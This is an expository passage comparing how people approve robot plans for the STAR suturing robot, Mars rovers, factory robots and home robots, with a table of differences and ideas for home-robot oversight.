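A surgical robot cannot rely on fixed surroundings. In 2022, a team led by researchers at Johns Hopkins University described tests of the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR), which sewed together two ends of intestine in live pigs by keyhole surgery. STAR is a research system and does not use a language model. Its software proposes plans for where the stitches should go, the operator selects one, and the robot places the stitches.

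Breathing moves the tissue in a regular rhythm, so the software tracks this movement and times the robot's actions to fit. But a lasting change in the tissue's shape can put the planned stitches in the wrong places. If the change exceeds a set threshold, the system prompts the operator for a new plan, which the operator must approve.

This is a practical answer to stale approval, and it works partly because the task is narrow. The designers know that whether the stitches are right depends on the position of the tissue, which a camera can measure. The threshold misses some other reasons to stop, such as a fall in the animal's blood pressure, so the people in the operating room still have to watch for those.

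### Which of these conditions a home has

A home robot that wipes windows has few of the conditions that make approval work in these three settings:

| | Mars rover | Factory robot | Suturing robot | Home robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Trained rover drivers | A trained technician | A surgical operator | Whoever is at home |
| Check before normal running | Simulation with a model of the rover | A slow run on the real machine | Proposed stitches to compare with the tissue | Often only a list of steps |
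| Surroundings | Almost static | Arranged for the robot | Moving, but the system measures the movement | People, pets and objects move without warning |
| When the plan no longer fits | The rover steers within its zones or stops | The robot stops | The operator approves a new plan | The software may write a new plan by itself |

Expertise is the most obvious difference, but the still ground on Mars may matter as much. Boulders stay in place between the photograph and the drive, so an orbital image can remain a good guide for a long time. Wake and colleagues assume a static scene, which is nearly true on Mars. A kitchen can change within a minute, so even the best reviewer could be checking a plan against an outdated picture.

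The people at risk also differ. A bad route on Mars can destroy an expensive machine and end its research, but there are no bystanders. Factories usually use fences or sensors to keep people away from fast robots. A home robot works beside people, including children, who have not read its plan.

The home has two advantages over Mars. The owner can see the room directly and knows things about it that no camera shows, such as which towel is for the dishes. The robot can also ask a question and get an answer in seconds, so it has less reason than a rover to decide alone when it is unsure.

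Some of these working practices would transfer to home robots. A robot could wipe the window once at a quarter of its normal speed while the owner watches and holds a stop button. The owner could mark the floor around the hob as out of bounds, much as rover planners mark ground on a map. Stopping would be harder to copy. A rover that halts on a slope can usually wait until the next day for a new plan, but a robot holding a pan of hot oil cannot.
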